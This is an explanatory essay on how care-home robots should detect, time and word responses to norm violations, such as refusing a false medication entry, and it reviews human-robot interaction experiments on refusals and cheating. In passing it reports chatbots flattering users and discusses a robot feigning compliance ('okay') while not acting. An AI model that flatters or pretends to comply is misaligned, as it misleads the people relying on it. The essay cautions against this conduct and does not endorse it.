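Handing over works only if the nurse can respond before the harm occurs and knows, or can find out, something the robot can't, such as whether the resident refused her tablets. If the nurse is working on the floor, the robot has little reason to do more than call her and describe what its camera showed. If the care worker is alone on the night shift, the robot needs another number to call and instructions for when nobody answers. The robot hasn't handed over until someone reads its message, and an unread message won't keep the resident from being in pain by ten o'clock.

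How long the robot can wait for a reply or better evidence depends on how much time is left and what can be undone. At eight o'clock it can wait a few minutes to see whether the care worker takes the tablets to the medicine room. A false entry is easy to correct until somebody uses it to decide the next dose, and then it may be too late. An accusation is always hard to take back. So the robot should act early when waiting would allow lasting harm, and hold off when its own response would cause it.

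Machines can judge these moments only roughly. Jindal and colleagues showed models computer-generated videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. But the clips lasted only five to ten seconds, and the researchers had removed those on which human raters disagreed most about the timing. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), a newer evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra's average timing error was about 4 seconds for warnings and 11 to 13 seconds for guidance and other interactions. An error of that size hardly matters for a resident's evening painkillers, but even 4 seconds could be too long to stop a child from swallowing a pill.

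### The case for restraint

Most of what a robot sees on a ward needs no response. A care worker who walks off with tablets may be about to come back with a glass of water, and a robot that interrupted him would embarrass him for no reason. Even a well-chosen intervention can be disruptive if it comes at the wrong moment, so *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) asks designers to distinguish moments when a system should help from moments when it should wait.

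Researchers have begun to build restraint into robots and to test for it. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that records the facts and a person's beliefs separately, and outputs "none" when help is unnecessary. If the care worker had misread yesterday's sheet as today's, such a robot could tell him that the dose is still due without mentioning theft. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) counts needless interventions as well as missed ones. Its test scenes include people reading, using a phone or chatting, whom the robot should leave alone.

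Under the benchmark, a robot should also withdraw politely when somebody declines its help. That is right when the robot is offering directions to the cinema, but less suitable when it is responding to a norm violation. The resident may refuse a reminder about her own tablets, but if the care worker tells the robot to mind its own business, he is refusing help meant for her. The robot can stop questioning him, but it should still call the nurse.

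People can also be harmed when a robot doesn't step in, and that harm is easier to overlook. Staff will complain about a robot that bothers them, but a resident with dementia may never report that she didn't get her painkillers. A care home that adjusted its robot only in response to complaints would gradually make it step in too rarely.

### Physical blocking and rescue

People can ignore a robot's question or argue with it, but they can't do that when the robot is standing in the doorway. Blocking also risks injury and may keep a care worker from another resident who needs him. Designers need an explicit policy on blocking because a robot can do it without anybody having chosen it. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that humanoid robots can influence people through timing, posture and position as well as speech, and the car that blocked two lanes had no instruction to do so.

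In the tablets case, the robot should not block the man even if it estimated a 97% chance of theft. Keeping him in the room would achieve little more than a phone call would, because the nurse can give the resident another dose and the recording will still exist in the morning.

Rescue is different because its purpose is to remove a danger, whoever is at fault. When a child has a pill in his mouth, the robot needs to estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether it can help. It doesn't need to determine whether his grandmother was careless. A small chance of poisoning can justify taking away a bottle, since a mistake would cause only some annoyance, but a 9% chance of theft is not enough to hold a man against his will.

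Many people believe that anyone who can prevent grave harm with little sacrifice has a duty to do so. A robot that is not a moral agent can't have such a duty, but a care home that puts one at a bedside has a duty to care for its residents. Managers who know that the robot can detect a fall would find it hard to defend switching off its alarm.

Beyond raising the alarm, the robot's response should depend on what its body can safely do. Jindal and colleagues gave models a robot's physical limits, such as 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that it could safely handle. Even the best model pointed to an unsuitable object in 38.6% of cases. A robot that misjudges its limits could hurt a falling resident by trying to catch her. It would do better to keep the floor clear, call for help and stay with her.

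The hardest cases are those where rescuing one person means using force against another. If a care worker is about to inject the wrong drug, the robot should first say "stop", because that is fast and does no harm if the robot is mistaken. Putting an arm in the way is defensible only if he carries on, the injury would be grave and no human can intervene in time. Even then, a struggle over the needle could injure somebody. In Malle's example, a drunk car owner needs to get her child to hospital. If the car refuses to let her drive, it may prevent a crash but the child may die, so it should at least call an ambulance. If no ambulance can come in time, the designer has to decide in advance how much risk to other road users is justified to save the child.

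## Choosing what to say

A robot that has decided to question the care worker or refuse his order still has to choose its words. The wording will suggest to him whether the robot would ever do what he asked and how harshly it judges him for asking. A designer can get either impression wrong even when the robot's decision is right.

### Checking an order before asking about it

A robot that asks "which one?" about a forbidden act seems willing to commit it. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe an algorithm that avoids this by checking every reading of an ambiguous order before the robot speaks. For each reading, the robot:

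1. makes a temporary copy of what it knows about the world, so that it can try out the action without doing anything;
2. looks for a series of steps that would carry out the order in that copy;
3. rejects the reading if any step or result is on its list of forbidden things, or if it lacks something it needs;
4. stores the reason for the rejection.

The robot's reply then depends on how many readings are left. Jackson and Williams demonstrated this with a simulated robot and five objects: two notebooks, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. The robot was not allowed to destroy anything or fetch the fragile vase.

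| Order | Acceptable readings | Robot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Both notebooks | Asks whether the person means the green one or the red one |
| "Get the vase" | The plastic vase | Says it assumes the person means the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts |
| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Explains that it can't destroy either notebook because destroying things is forbidden |

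In the vase example, the robot starts to act without waiting for an answer. Jackson and Williams chose this to save time for people who give orders in good faith, and it is fairly safe because the robot has already checked the action. The robot could still fetch the wrong object if the person meant a third vase that it can't see, so they suggest that it ask for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

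A medical record is such a place. Suppose the resident swallowed an antibiotic before the care worker pocketed her painkillers, and he now tells the robot to "record her dose as given". The robot could ask whether he means the antibiotic, and add that it can't record the painkillers because it didn't see her take them. This may give an honest care worker the entry he wanted without giving a thief a false one.

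To test the algorithm, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people in the United States one of two videos. In both, somebody arrives at an empty office, decides they deserve a bonus and asks the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether they mean the green box or the red one. In the other, Pepper gives the algorithm's reply, that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

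Participants who heard the refusal were less likely to think that the robot would consider the theft permissible, with a Bayes factor of about 12,900. They also considered the theft less permissible themselves, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, which is strong evidence but much weaker than the evidence for the first result. They rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

The experiment compared a refusal only with a question, so a plain "no" might have worked as well as the algorithm's rather clumsy sentence. The robot spoke in both videos, so the results can't show whether the refusal strengthened the norm against stealing or only avoided weakening it. The video with the question also ended before the robot would have refused. Jackson and Williams expect that a later refusal would have narrowed the gap between the groups but not closed it.

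The person in the video also made the robot's task easy by saying "steal". A real thief would ask it to fetch the cash box. A care-home robot receives the order "record the dose as given" many times a day, and the algorithm helps only if the robot can work out that this particular entry would be false.

### Which reason to give

Briggs and colleagues list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it. If the order fails one of them, the robot has a reason to give. The refusals in this table are invented:

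| Condition | What the robot could say if the order fails it |
|---|---|
| The robot knows how to do it | "I don't know how to change a dressing." |
| It is physically able to | "I'm not strong enough to lift him." |
| It has nothing more urgent to do | "I'm answering a call from room six, so I can't come yet." |
| Its role obliges it to do this for this person | "I only take instructions about medicine from staff." |
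| Doing it would not violate a norm | "I can't record a dose that I didn't see her take." |

Hardly anyone objects to a robot that refuses because it is unable or busy. Briggs and colleagues defend the other grounds for refusal with cases in which obedience would be absurd. In one, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. If somebody orders a robot to walk off a cliff, an objection alerts a person who has made a mistake and protects the robot's owner from one who means harm.

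Briggs and colleagues see a refusal as the start of a conversation. They rewrite Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which an engineer on Mercury sends a robot for selenium without mentioning how urgently the base needs it. In Asimov's version, the robot gets stuck between obeying the order and protecting itself. In the new version, it reports that vapours near the deposit would damage it. The engineer then realises what he forgot to mention and replies that the humans may die without the selenium, so the robot goes.

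The same thing could happen at the bedside. An honest care worker who hears "I didn't see her take them" can tell the robot to enter the dose as refused. But a care worker who is stealing the tablets learns from the same sentence what to claim, and may answer that the resident took them while the robot was in the corridor. The designer therefore has to decide which of the robot's refusals a person's word can overturn. A nurse's word should be enough to change the robot's priorities. If the care worker says he saw the resident swallow the tablets, the robot could record the claim under his name without confirming it.

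Some orders are both wrong and impossible to carry out. Suppose the record system is down when the care worker asks the robot for the false entry. If the robot mentions only the fault, he may conclude that it would have made the entry had the system been working. If it mentions only the rule against false entries, he may think the system is working. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people which reasons they would want to hear in such cases.

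In their videos, a Nao robot stands between two people, one of them asleep. The other orders it to push a cup onto the sleeper, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which makes nine orders that vary in how wrong they are and how hard for the robot. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the orders. For each one, they watched the robot refuse in four ways and chose the refusal they preferred:

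| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot had a 10%, 50% or 100% chance of failing, depending on the order | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot had a 10%, 50% or 100% chance of failing, depending on the order | 13 |

89% of the choices included the moral reason. Participants were divided about adding the practical one, and the split was nearly the same for all three orders. They chose both reasons 42 times each for the empty cup, the water and the coffee.

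Those who wanted only the moral reason thought the robot's skill at throwing should not affect whether it throws coffee at somebody. Those who wanted both reasons often wanted to know the robot's limits, since a user might one day ask it to throw something away. A few hoped people would stop making such requests if they knew the robot couldn't carry them out.

Hanson and colleagues had already told participants what the robot found difficult, so the practical reason gave them no new information. That reason would be more useful to staff who don't know the robot well. Participants rated even the order with the empty cup as fairly wrong (4.7 out of 7), so the results may not apply to trivial breaches. A care-home robot should probably always give the moral reason, and add the practical one when somebody needs it. For example, the nurse in charge needs to know that the record system is down.

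A moral reason can refer to a norm or to a role. A robot refusing an order can name the rule that the order would break, or it can say something like "If I obeyed, I would not be a good teammate". Hanson and colleagues describe research by Ruchen Wen and others that compared the two kinds of reason and found that people's preference depended on the context. Interest in role-based reasons comes partly from Confucian ethics, which derives duties from relationships.

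The teammate version is risky on a night shift, because the care worker may believe that good teammates cover for each other. The robot could instead appeal to its role towards the resident ("I'm here to look after her"), or to the rule about records, which is harder to dispute.

The robot must also decide what it is objecting to. Briggs and colleagues point out that giving an improper order breaks a further norm against asking others to do wrong. A robot could say that it would be a bad robot if it obeyed, or that the person giving the order is a bad person for asking. The second reply blames the person much more. In the care home, the robot has grounds to object to the entry but not to the person's character.

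Briggs and colleagues advise against saying "okay" to avoid the argument and then not making the entry, because this deceives people about what the robot will do, and they may stop trusting it when they find out. The care worker would also leave believing the robot had approved.

### How harsh to be

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the theory of politeness that most of this research uses. They call a person's public self-image "face" and divide it into two parts. Positive face is the wish that others approve of who we are and what we want, and negative face is the wish to act freely. A refusal on moral grounds threatens both, because it expresses disapproval of what someone wants and stops them from getting it. How serious the threat is depends on the speakers' relative power, how well they know each other and how much is at stake.

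Jackson, Wen and Williams predicted in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a refusal works best when its face threat is proportional to the violation. In their 2019 experiment, 58 people watched videos in which Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet.

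Pepper answers with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Participants saw all four combinations and rated the harshness of each reply on a scale from "not enough" to "too much":

| | Question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks for a hint** | About right | Far too harsh |
| **Asks about the wallet** | Probably not harsh enough | About right |

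This is the predicted pattern, but most of the evidence for it comes from one of the four conditions, the rebuke in response to the hint. The Bayes factor for that rebuke being too harsh was about 89,000, while those for the other three conditions were between 1.4 and 3, which is weak evidence. That rebuke was also the only reply that clearly made the robot less likeable.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that an unsure robot should lean towards the milder reply. That is sensible if the robot is meant to stay on good terms with people, but the experiment did not measure whether a mild reply is too lenient. Reassuringly, participants thought looking in the wallet equally impermissible after either reply, perhaps because neither reply implied that the robot might look.

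### Four styles of refusal

People have subtler ways to soften criticism than choosing between a question and a rebuke. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested four that linguists have described. They recruited 31 people from an engineering university to play "Riley", who is building a circuit with a colleague called Sam and a talking robot head. While Sam is in the restroom, Riley makes improper requests of the robot:

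- to hand over the code that Sam will use to collect payment;
- to take five minutes off the team's recorded time;
- to agree that Sam is unqualified for the task;
- to pretend, as a joke, not to recognise Sam.

Each participant tried every combination of request and reply. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) then repeated the study online with 200 people, who each watched four short videos. Participants in both studies considered the theft of the code the worst request and the joke the mildest, and placed the other two about equally in between.

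The table gives average ratings from the replication. Effectiveness and appropriateness are rated from 1 to 7, and higher is better. The last column compares the reply's harshness with the wrongness of the request, where 4 is an exact match and lower means the reply was too polite.

| Style | Robot's reply | Effective | Appropriate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt ("bald on record") | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
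| Formal ("negative politeness") | Apologises, then says that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Familiar ("positive politeness") | Calls Riley "friend" and asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Vague ("off record") | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

Participants expected the two direct styles, blunt and formal, to work better than the two indirect ones. The students had ranked the styles in the same order, rating the direct replies 5.32 and 5.00 and the indirect ones 4.12 and 3.65. These are opinions about what would work on Riley, and nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's behaviour.

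Mott and colleagues suggest that a robot that says "friend" and "us" implies a closeness that people don't think it has. One participant in the replication complained that some replies contained neither a yes nor a no, and asked how a team member was supposed to know which the robot meant. The robot's delivery may have made things worse, since machines have difficulty sounding light-hearted and the vague replies may have seemed passive-aggressive.

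Mott and colleagues also tested for proportionality in both studies. They predicted that harsher replies would seem more fitting and more effective for serious violations, and gentler ones for minor violations, but they did not find this pattern. In the first study, the data on fit were about 10 times as probable if there was no such pattern as if there was one. In the replication, they were about 22 times as probable.

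The students, however, rated the blunt and formal replies equally appropriate when Riley asked for Sam's code, but preferred the formal one when Riley insulted Sam. Mott and colleagues therefore recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot always speaks directly, using blunt language for violations with material consequences and formal language for those that hurt feelings.

There is good evidence for being direct, but little for switching between the two direct styles. In the replication, effectiveness no longer depended on the pairing of style and violation, and the result for appropriateness was inconclusive. Participants rated the formal reply about as effective as the blunt one and more appropriate overall, so a robot that used the formal reply for every violation would have scored well on both measures. Participants also judged the formal reply the most over-polite of the four,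 so apparently a robot's reply doesn't have to match the offence for people to find it appropriate.

Mott and colleagues still think that people care about proportionality, and suggest that the violations they tested were too similar to reveal it. All four were requests, and none was as bad as a slap or as trivial as a loud sneeze. The replies may also have been too similar. People in the replication rated the blunt reply only 3.83 on a scale from 1 (extremely polite) to 7 (extremely harsh), so the study never tested a reply they found really harsh.

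Participants' comments show what else might affect the right tone. One wrote that the robot could reply more harshly if Riley had made such requests before, but should be more polite the first time. Others asked whether the robot had authority over the team, like a manager. This matters because a formal sentence can sound threatening when the speaker has the power to dock your pay. About 20 participants worried about what the robot might record or pass on.

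For the care worker, these findings support a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't record a dose that I didn't see her take." It is direct and formal, includes the moral reason and does not accuse him of anything.

### A formula for proportionality

Wen and Williams tried to express proportionality as a calculation. They start from the idea that a remark has moral value if it corrects people's beliefs about how serious a violation was, and a social cost if it embarrasses the violator. The utility of a remark is the sum of two parts:

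- moral part = the sum over all observers of |Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|
- social part = minus the sum over all observers of Iᵢ × F

Sₐ is the actual severity of the violation, Sᵢ is the severity observer i sees in it, and S꜀ is the severity the remark conveys. Iᵢ is how much the violator cares about their image in front of observer i, and F is the face threat of the remark. The violator counts as one of the observers.

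Suppose that a care worker insults a trainee who has dropped a tray, and that another colleague is watching. The insult has a severity of 6. The offender rates it 2 and the bystander 4, so their errors are 4 and 2. The image weights are 0.3 for the offender and 0.5 for the bystander. The robot is considering three remarks:

| Remark | Severity conveyed | Face threat | Moral part | Social part | Utility |
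|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's all stay friendly." | 3 | 1 | (4 − 3) + (2 − 3) = 0 | −0.8 × 1 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
| "That was an insult, and she didn't deserve it." | 6 | 3 | (4 − 0) + (2 − 0) = 6 | −0.8 × 3 = −2.4 | 3.6 |
| "You're a bully and shouldn't work here." | 8 | 6 | (4 − 2) + (2 − 2) = 2 | −0.8 × 6 = −4.8 | −2.8 |

The accurate remark is the best of the three. The mild remark leads the offender to take the insult slightly more seriously but the bystander to take it less seriously, so these effects cancel out and only the offender's embarrassment remains. The harsh remark overstates the offence and embarrasses the offender most.

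Wen and Williams also offer a version that penalises dishonesty by subtracting β × |Sₐ − S꜀| for each observer. The weight β could be higher for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide. If β is 0.5, the mild remark falls to −3.8 and the harsh one to −4.8, while the accurate one stays at 3.6.

The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that everyone accepts what the robot conveys. If the offender ignores the robot because he regards it as equipment, the moral part of the accurate remark shrinks from 6 to 2 and its utility falls to −0.4. The robot would then do better to say nothing, provided nobody takes its silence as approval. If both people concluded from its silence that the insult was harmless, silence would score −6.

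An audience causes another problem. Bystanders who already rate the insult at 6 learn nothing from the remark, but each adds to the embarrassment. Three such bystanders, each with a weight of 0.5, would lower the accurate remark's utility from 3.6 to −0.9, so the robot would keep quiet because of people who already agreed that the insult was wrong. Wen and Williams recognise part of this problem. They point out that losing face in front of 12 people instead of 2 is a bigger change than losing it in front of 112 instead of 102, so the penalty for embarrassment should rise more slowly as the audience grows.

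They call the model naive and present it mainly to show what it omits. The most serious omission is the victim's wishes. The trainee might be glad of the support, or she might want to answer for herself and feel that the robot has made her look helpless. The accurate remark would score 3.6 even if she had asked the robot to stay out of it.

The formula also treats all embarrassment as harmful. Wen and Williams mention that victims may feel better when somebody calls out the offender, that people may remember a harsh reply for longer, and that Confucian ethics values a sense of shame as part of moral growth. But they warn that a robot that gave these benefits too much weight might look for opportunities to shame people in public. Tuning the formula would not settle the separate question of whether a rebuke respects the person who receives it.

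A formula like this can rank remarks but not write them. Briggs and colleagues warned in 2021 against leaving the writing to language models, because people react to small differences in phrasing that a model like GPT-3 didn't account for. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested flattered users, which suggests that a model may still make a refusal too soft. Designers could write the few most important refusals themselves, including the one about unseen doses, and let a model phrase the rest.

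### Replying to sexist abuse

Matching a robot's tone to people's expectations can also reinforce their prejudices. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) found that people considered it more acceptable for a male robot to refuse an order than for a female one. If designers chose whatever tone earned the best ratings, robots with female voices would end up more submissive.

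Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, tried the opposite. They showed videos to 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school. In the videos, a robot with a female face and voice encourages two young people to study robotics, and says that it would especially like to work with girls because "the future is too important to be left to men". A male actor insults it. In the version for older pupils, he adds that girls belong in the kitchen. The robot then replies in one of three ways:

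- It declines to engage ("I won't respond to that"), which is one of the replies that Apple's assistant Siri gave to insults at the time.
- It gives a reason, saying that gender-balanced teams make better robots.
- It calls him an idiot and says that it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot more credible when it gave a reasoned reply or retaliated verbally than when it declined to engage, while boys' ratings of its credibility did not differ between the three responses. The reasoned reply may also have reduced boys' bias about girls and computing.

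*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, a follow-up by Winkle, Jackson and colleagues, tested the replies with 225 adults at universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan. The reasoned reply again made the robot more credible than declining to engage did (Bayes factor 7.9), with no sign that this depended on participants' gender or country. The evidence on the retaliatory reply was inconclusive, and none of the replies changed participants' views about women in computing.

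Countries differed more when participants chose how the robot should have responded. The options were to avoid the subject, to hit back, or to show understanding for the speaker with or without an apology:

| Preferred reply | Sweden | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, without an apology | 55% of men, 70% of women | 63% of men, 82% of women | 43% of men, 57% of women |
| Understanding, with an apology | 10% of men, no women | 8% of men, no women | 29% of men, 24% of women |

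Understanding without an apology was the most popular choice in every country. Hitting back came second in Sweden and the United States but last in Japan, where an apology came second. The evidence for a difference between countries came from the women. About a quarter of the women in Japan chose an apology, while none did elsewhere. Among the men, the evidence was against a difference between countries.

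These comparisons are rough. The Japanese participants watched European actors dubbed into English, with Japanese subtitles. More of them also came from the social sciences, while the Americans were mostly engineers and computer scientists. University students and staff may also react differently from care workers.

The most popular choice is a questionable guide to what a robot should say. One example that participants read was "I understand why you might feel that way". With this reply, the robot doesn't tell the speaker that his remark was wrong, and bystanders could easily take it as agreement. Winkle and colleagues object to the apologetic version on similar grounds, because it presents a woman's voice as tolerant of abuse. Researchers in South Korea had earlier recommended such replies for making abusers feel guilty.

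Participants could not choose the reasoned reply because it wasn't among the four options. But people who had seen the robot give that reply made only positive comments about it in Sweden and Japan, and all but one of the comments in the United States were positive. The exception came from a woman who wanted the robot to be more direct and to support the woman in the video. A designer who doesn't know who will be in the room could reasonably start with the reasoned reply.

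## Does intervention change what people do?

Most of the evidence about wording comes from people who rated a robot's reply to somebody else. They judged what they thought would work, and they had nothing to lose by approving of a refusal. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers recorded what people did after a robot protested, watched them, hinted that they were cheating or gave them moral advice. Protest has the clearest effect in these experiments, while a sentence of moral advice before the act seems to have very little.

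### A robot that pleads for its tower

In the best-known protest experiments, participants believe they are testing whether a robot understands speech. They can order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans. Nao has just finished building the red tower and said that it is proud of the work. Under the instructions, at least one tower must fall, and more would be better.

If a participant orders Nao to knock down the red tower, it objects, "But I just built the red tower." After a second order, it pleads that it worked really hard on the tower. After a third, it kneels, puts its head in its hands and sobs. If it gets a fourth order, it shuffles over to the tower and obeys.

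A robot's protest made a large difference to what people did in the first experiment of this kind, which Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report in *When Robots Object*. About half of the participants left the red tower standing when the robot protested. When it obeyed without protest, every participant had it knock the tower down.

Their own experiment tested whether this depends on the robot's voice. Nao spoke its protests to half of the 42 students, and the other half read the same words on a laptop, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protests spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read them, a difference too small to mean much. The paper concludes that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, which is odd because more students spared the tower in the written group.

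The robot's appearance doesn't seem to matter much. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference between a small humanoid and a robot that did not look human. A care home robot could therefore probably object through a cheap screen, as long as the care worker reads it.

Hesitation did not reliably predict what students did in the end. After some protest, 29 of the 42 turned to another tower, but 13 of those 29 still had the red one knocked down.

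The experiment also made it easy to give in, because a student who spared the red tower could still complete the task with the other two and lost nothing. The care worker would lose the painkillers, or at least his cover story. The robot also pleaded for its own work and gave no moral reason. When students in the spoken group explained why they had spared the tower, four of the six who answered mentioned the robot's emotional display. A robot that says "I can't record a dose that I didn't see her take" makes a different kind of appeal, which nobody has tested in this way.

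Nao also complied at the fourth order, so the experiment measured whether people withdraw an order. A robot that refuses to make a false entry takes no part in the deception, even if the care worker doesn't change his mind. He can still type the entry himself, and these experiments don't show how many people would.

### A robot that only watches

If people behave better when somebody is looking, a robot might influence them without saying anything. Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty*, tested this with 60 people in Pittsburgh. Participants saw a square of dots for 1.25 seconds and said which half contained more. At first they earned 10 cents for a correct answer and 1 cent for a wrong one. Later, choosing one side always earned them 10 cents and choosing the other 1 cent, although the instructions still asked for accuracy.

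Some participants worked alone. Others shared the room with an experimenter or an expressive robotic head, which glanced around the room and sometimes at them. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see the participant's screen.

People make honest mistakes in such a task, so Hoffman and colleagues took the share of trials in which a person wrongly chose the well-paid side and subtracted the share in which they wrongly chose the badly paid side. Someone who made the first error in 30% of trials and the second in 5% would score 0.25. The average score was 0.286 for people working alone, 0.201 for those with the experimenter and 0.199 for those with the robot.

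Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the robot reduced cheating as much as a person did, but their evidence for any reduction is weak. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who were alone, with the robot or with a person (p = 0.71). The difference in cheating scores barely reached significance (p = 0.05), after the researchers pooled the robot and human groups and used a one-sided test.

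Participants also rated how guilty they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 1.5 with the robot and 2.4 with the experimenter. So even if a robot deters some cheating, people may feel less bad about the cheating they still do.

Some of the same researchers then ran a study outside the laboratory. In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) put a tray of sweets marked "Reserved" in a busy student common area. In three sessions nobody sat beside it, in three a person sat there reading, and in three a robot with an animated face stood there. The robot swayed, blinked and looked about at random but never spoke. A researcher sitting six to eight metres away counted passers-by, and the team checked the counts against video from a hidden camera.

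| Beside the tray | People who passed within two metres | Looked | Took a snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 308 | 106 | 9 |
| A person | 210 | 95 | 2 |
| A robot | 303 | 219 | 15 |

The robot attracted far more attention than the person did, and more people stole in its presence. One student had a friend turn the robot round so that he could take a cookie, and another told his friend that the robot wasn't listening.

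But 13 of the 15 thefts in front of the robot happened in a single session. In the other two robot sessions, two of 171 passers-by took something, close to the rate when a person was at the table. People also copied one another, so one student's theft could lead to others. Forlizzi and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests on such small numbers. Their study shows that a watching robot can fail badly in public, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

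Differences between the two settings could explain the results. Participants in Pittsburgh were alone with the robot and had been told it was there to instruct them. The students in the common area did not know what the robot was for, and could watch other people take sweets without consequences. Night staff in a care home would differ from both groups, because they would work beside the same robot for months and learn exactly what it detects.

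### A robot that notices cheating

*Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing a robot that responds to a violation. In the study, 123 people at a Swedish university played a game on a tablet. Players silently guessed whether the higher number would be on the top or the bottom of a virtual die, threw it, and only then reported their guess. They earned the number on the side they reported, so players who had guessed wrong could earn more by lying.

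An honest player would pick the higher side half the time and average 168 points over 48 throws. Players who reached 210 points got a second cinema ticket.

A third of the participants played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, which made neutral remarks such as "This is a fun game." For the rest, Pepper received their results from the tablet and commented after each of the first three rounds of twelve throws. If the score in a round was suspiciously high, its comments included "Do not be a cheater" and "That is an unusual amount of luck." Otherwise it said only how many throws were left.

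By the last round, players had heard all three comments:

| Group | Share of throws on which players claimed the higher side, last round |
|---|---|
| Alone | 76% |
| Pepper making neutral remarks | 72% |
| Pepper responding to high scores | 60% |
| Expected from honest players | 50% |

People with the responsive robot still cheated, but their results were only 10 percentage points above what honest play would produce, compared with 26 for people playing alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). The difference between the two robots narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), so the experiment doesn't firmly show that the comments about cheating caused the reduction. The neutral robot had little effect by itself, though, which suggests that they did.

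Petisca and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have worried about how they looked to the robot, or the comments may have made them admit to themselves that they were cheating. The researchers lean towards the second, because players did not feel significantly more watched by the responsive robot than by the neutral one. In the care home, this would be a reason for the robot to mention what it saw rather than give a general reminder that somebody is watching.

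In an earlier experiment by Petisca's team, described in the 2022 paper, a robot that silently watched people play a die game appeared to prevent cheating, but one that also talked them through the game from a script did not. The researchers suspect that the scripted talk showed people how little the robot understood. If they are right, people assume a silent robot has abilities it may not have, and designers who make it talk risk undoing that assumption.

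Pepper's task was also much easier than a care robot's. It had the exact score, but an honest player can also get a high score by luck. Petisca and colleagues set the threshold at a score that honest players would reach in about 5% of rounds. An honest player's chance of staying below it for three rounds is 0.95³, or about 86%, so roughly one honest player in seven would hear at least one insinuating comment. A player can ignore such a comment in a short game, but a care worker who heard one every few nights would have good reason to complain.

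### Moral advice before the act

A robot could also speak before anybody has done anything wrong. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Robots as Moral Advisors* that some research has shown robots mediating conflicts within teams, and argue that it would be even better for robots to prevent violations than only to help repair the damage.

Researchers tested this online with 199 people in the United States, who watched videos of a Nao robot. Participants rolled a virtual die on another website and reported the first number. A 1 earned 10 cents, and each higher number earned 20 cents more, up to 90 cents for a 5. A 6 earned nothing. The researchers could not see the rolls, but if everyone was honest, each number should make up about a sixth of the reports, so an excess of fives would show that some people were lying.

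Before the roll, the robot gave some participants one of three pieces of advice:

- **Rule:** cheating to get a bigger bonus is morally wrong.
- **Identity:** cheating to get a bigger bonus "will make you a cheater".
- **Role:** a good member of the community of online workers would not cheat at the others' expense.

The identity version came from research on human advisers, in which "Don't be a cheater" had worked better than "Don't cheat". The robot's advice was ineffective overall, with only preliminary signs that the rule worked better than the other two versions. People who care a lot about winning and status were more likely to cheat, especially after the identity advice.

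The experiment made it hard for advice to show an effect, because the robot had already said in the general instructions that anyone who cheated would leave less money for the next participant. The comparison group seems to have heard this warning too, so the study measured the effect of adding one more moral sentence to it.

Kim's team then compared a robot adviser with a human one in *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, again using videos. They found that the advice about roles could reduce cheating when a human gave it, but none of the three versions worked when the robot gave it. This makes it harder to blame the earlier failure on the videos or the wording, because one version did work when a person delivered it on video.

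The largest test comes from a later paper by Kim, Wen, de Visser and colleagues in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Across three studies with 1,693 people, they did not find that a robot's advice deterred cheating. Introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacities didn't help either. With that many participants, a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

Kim and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. They attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be restricting one's freedom. People can easily ignore a gadget that recites a rule, but they may be provoked into defying a machine that seems to be passing moral judgement.

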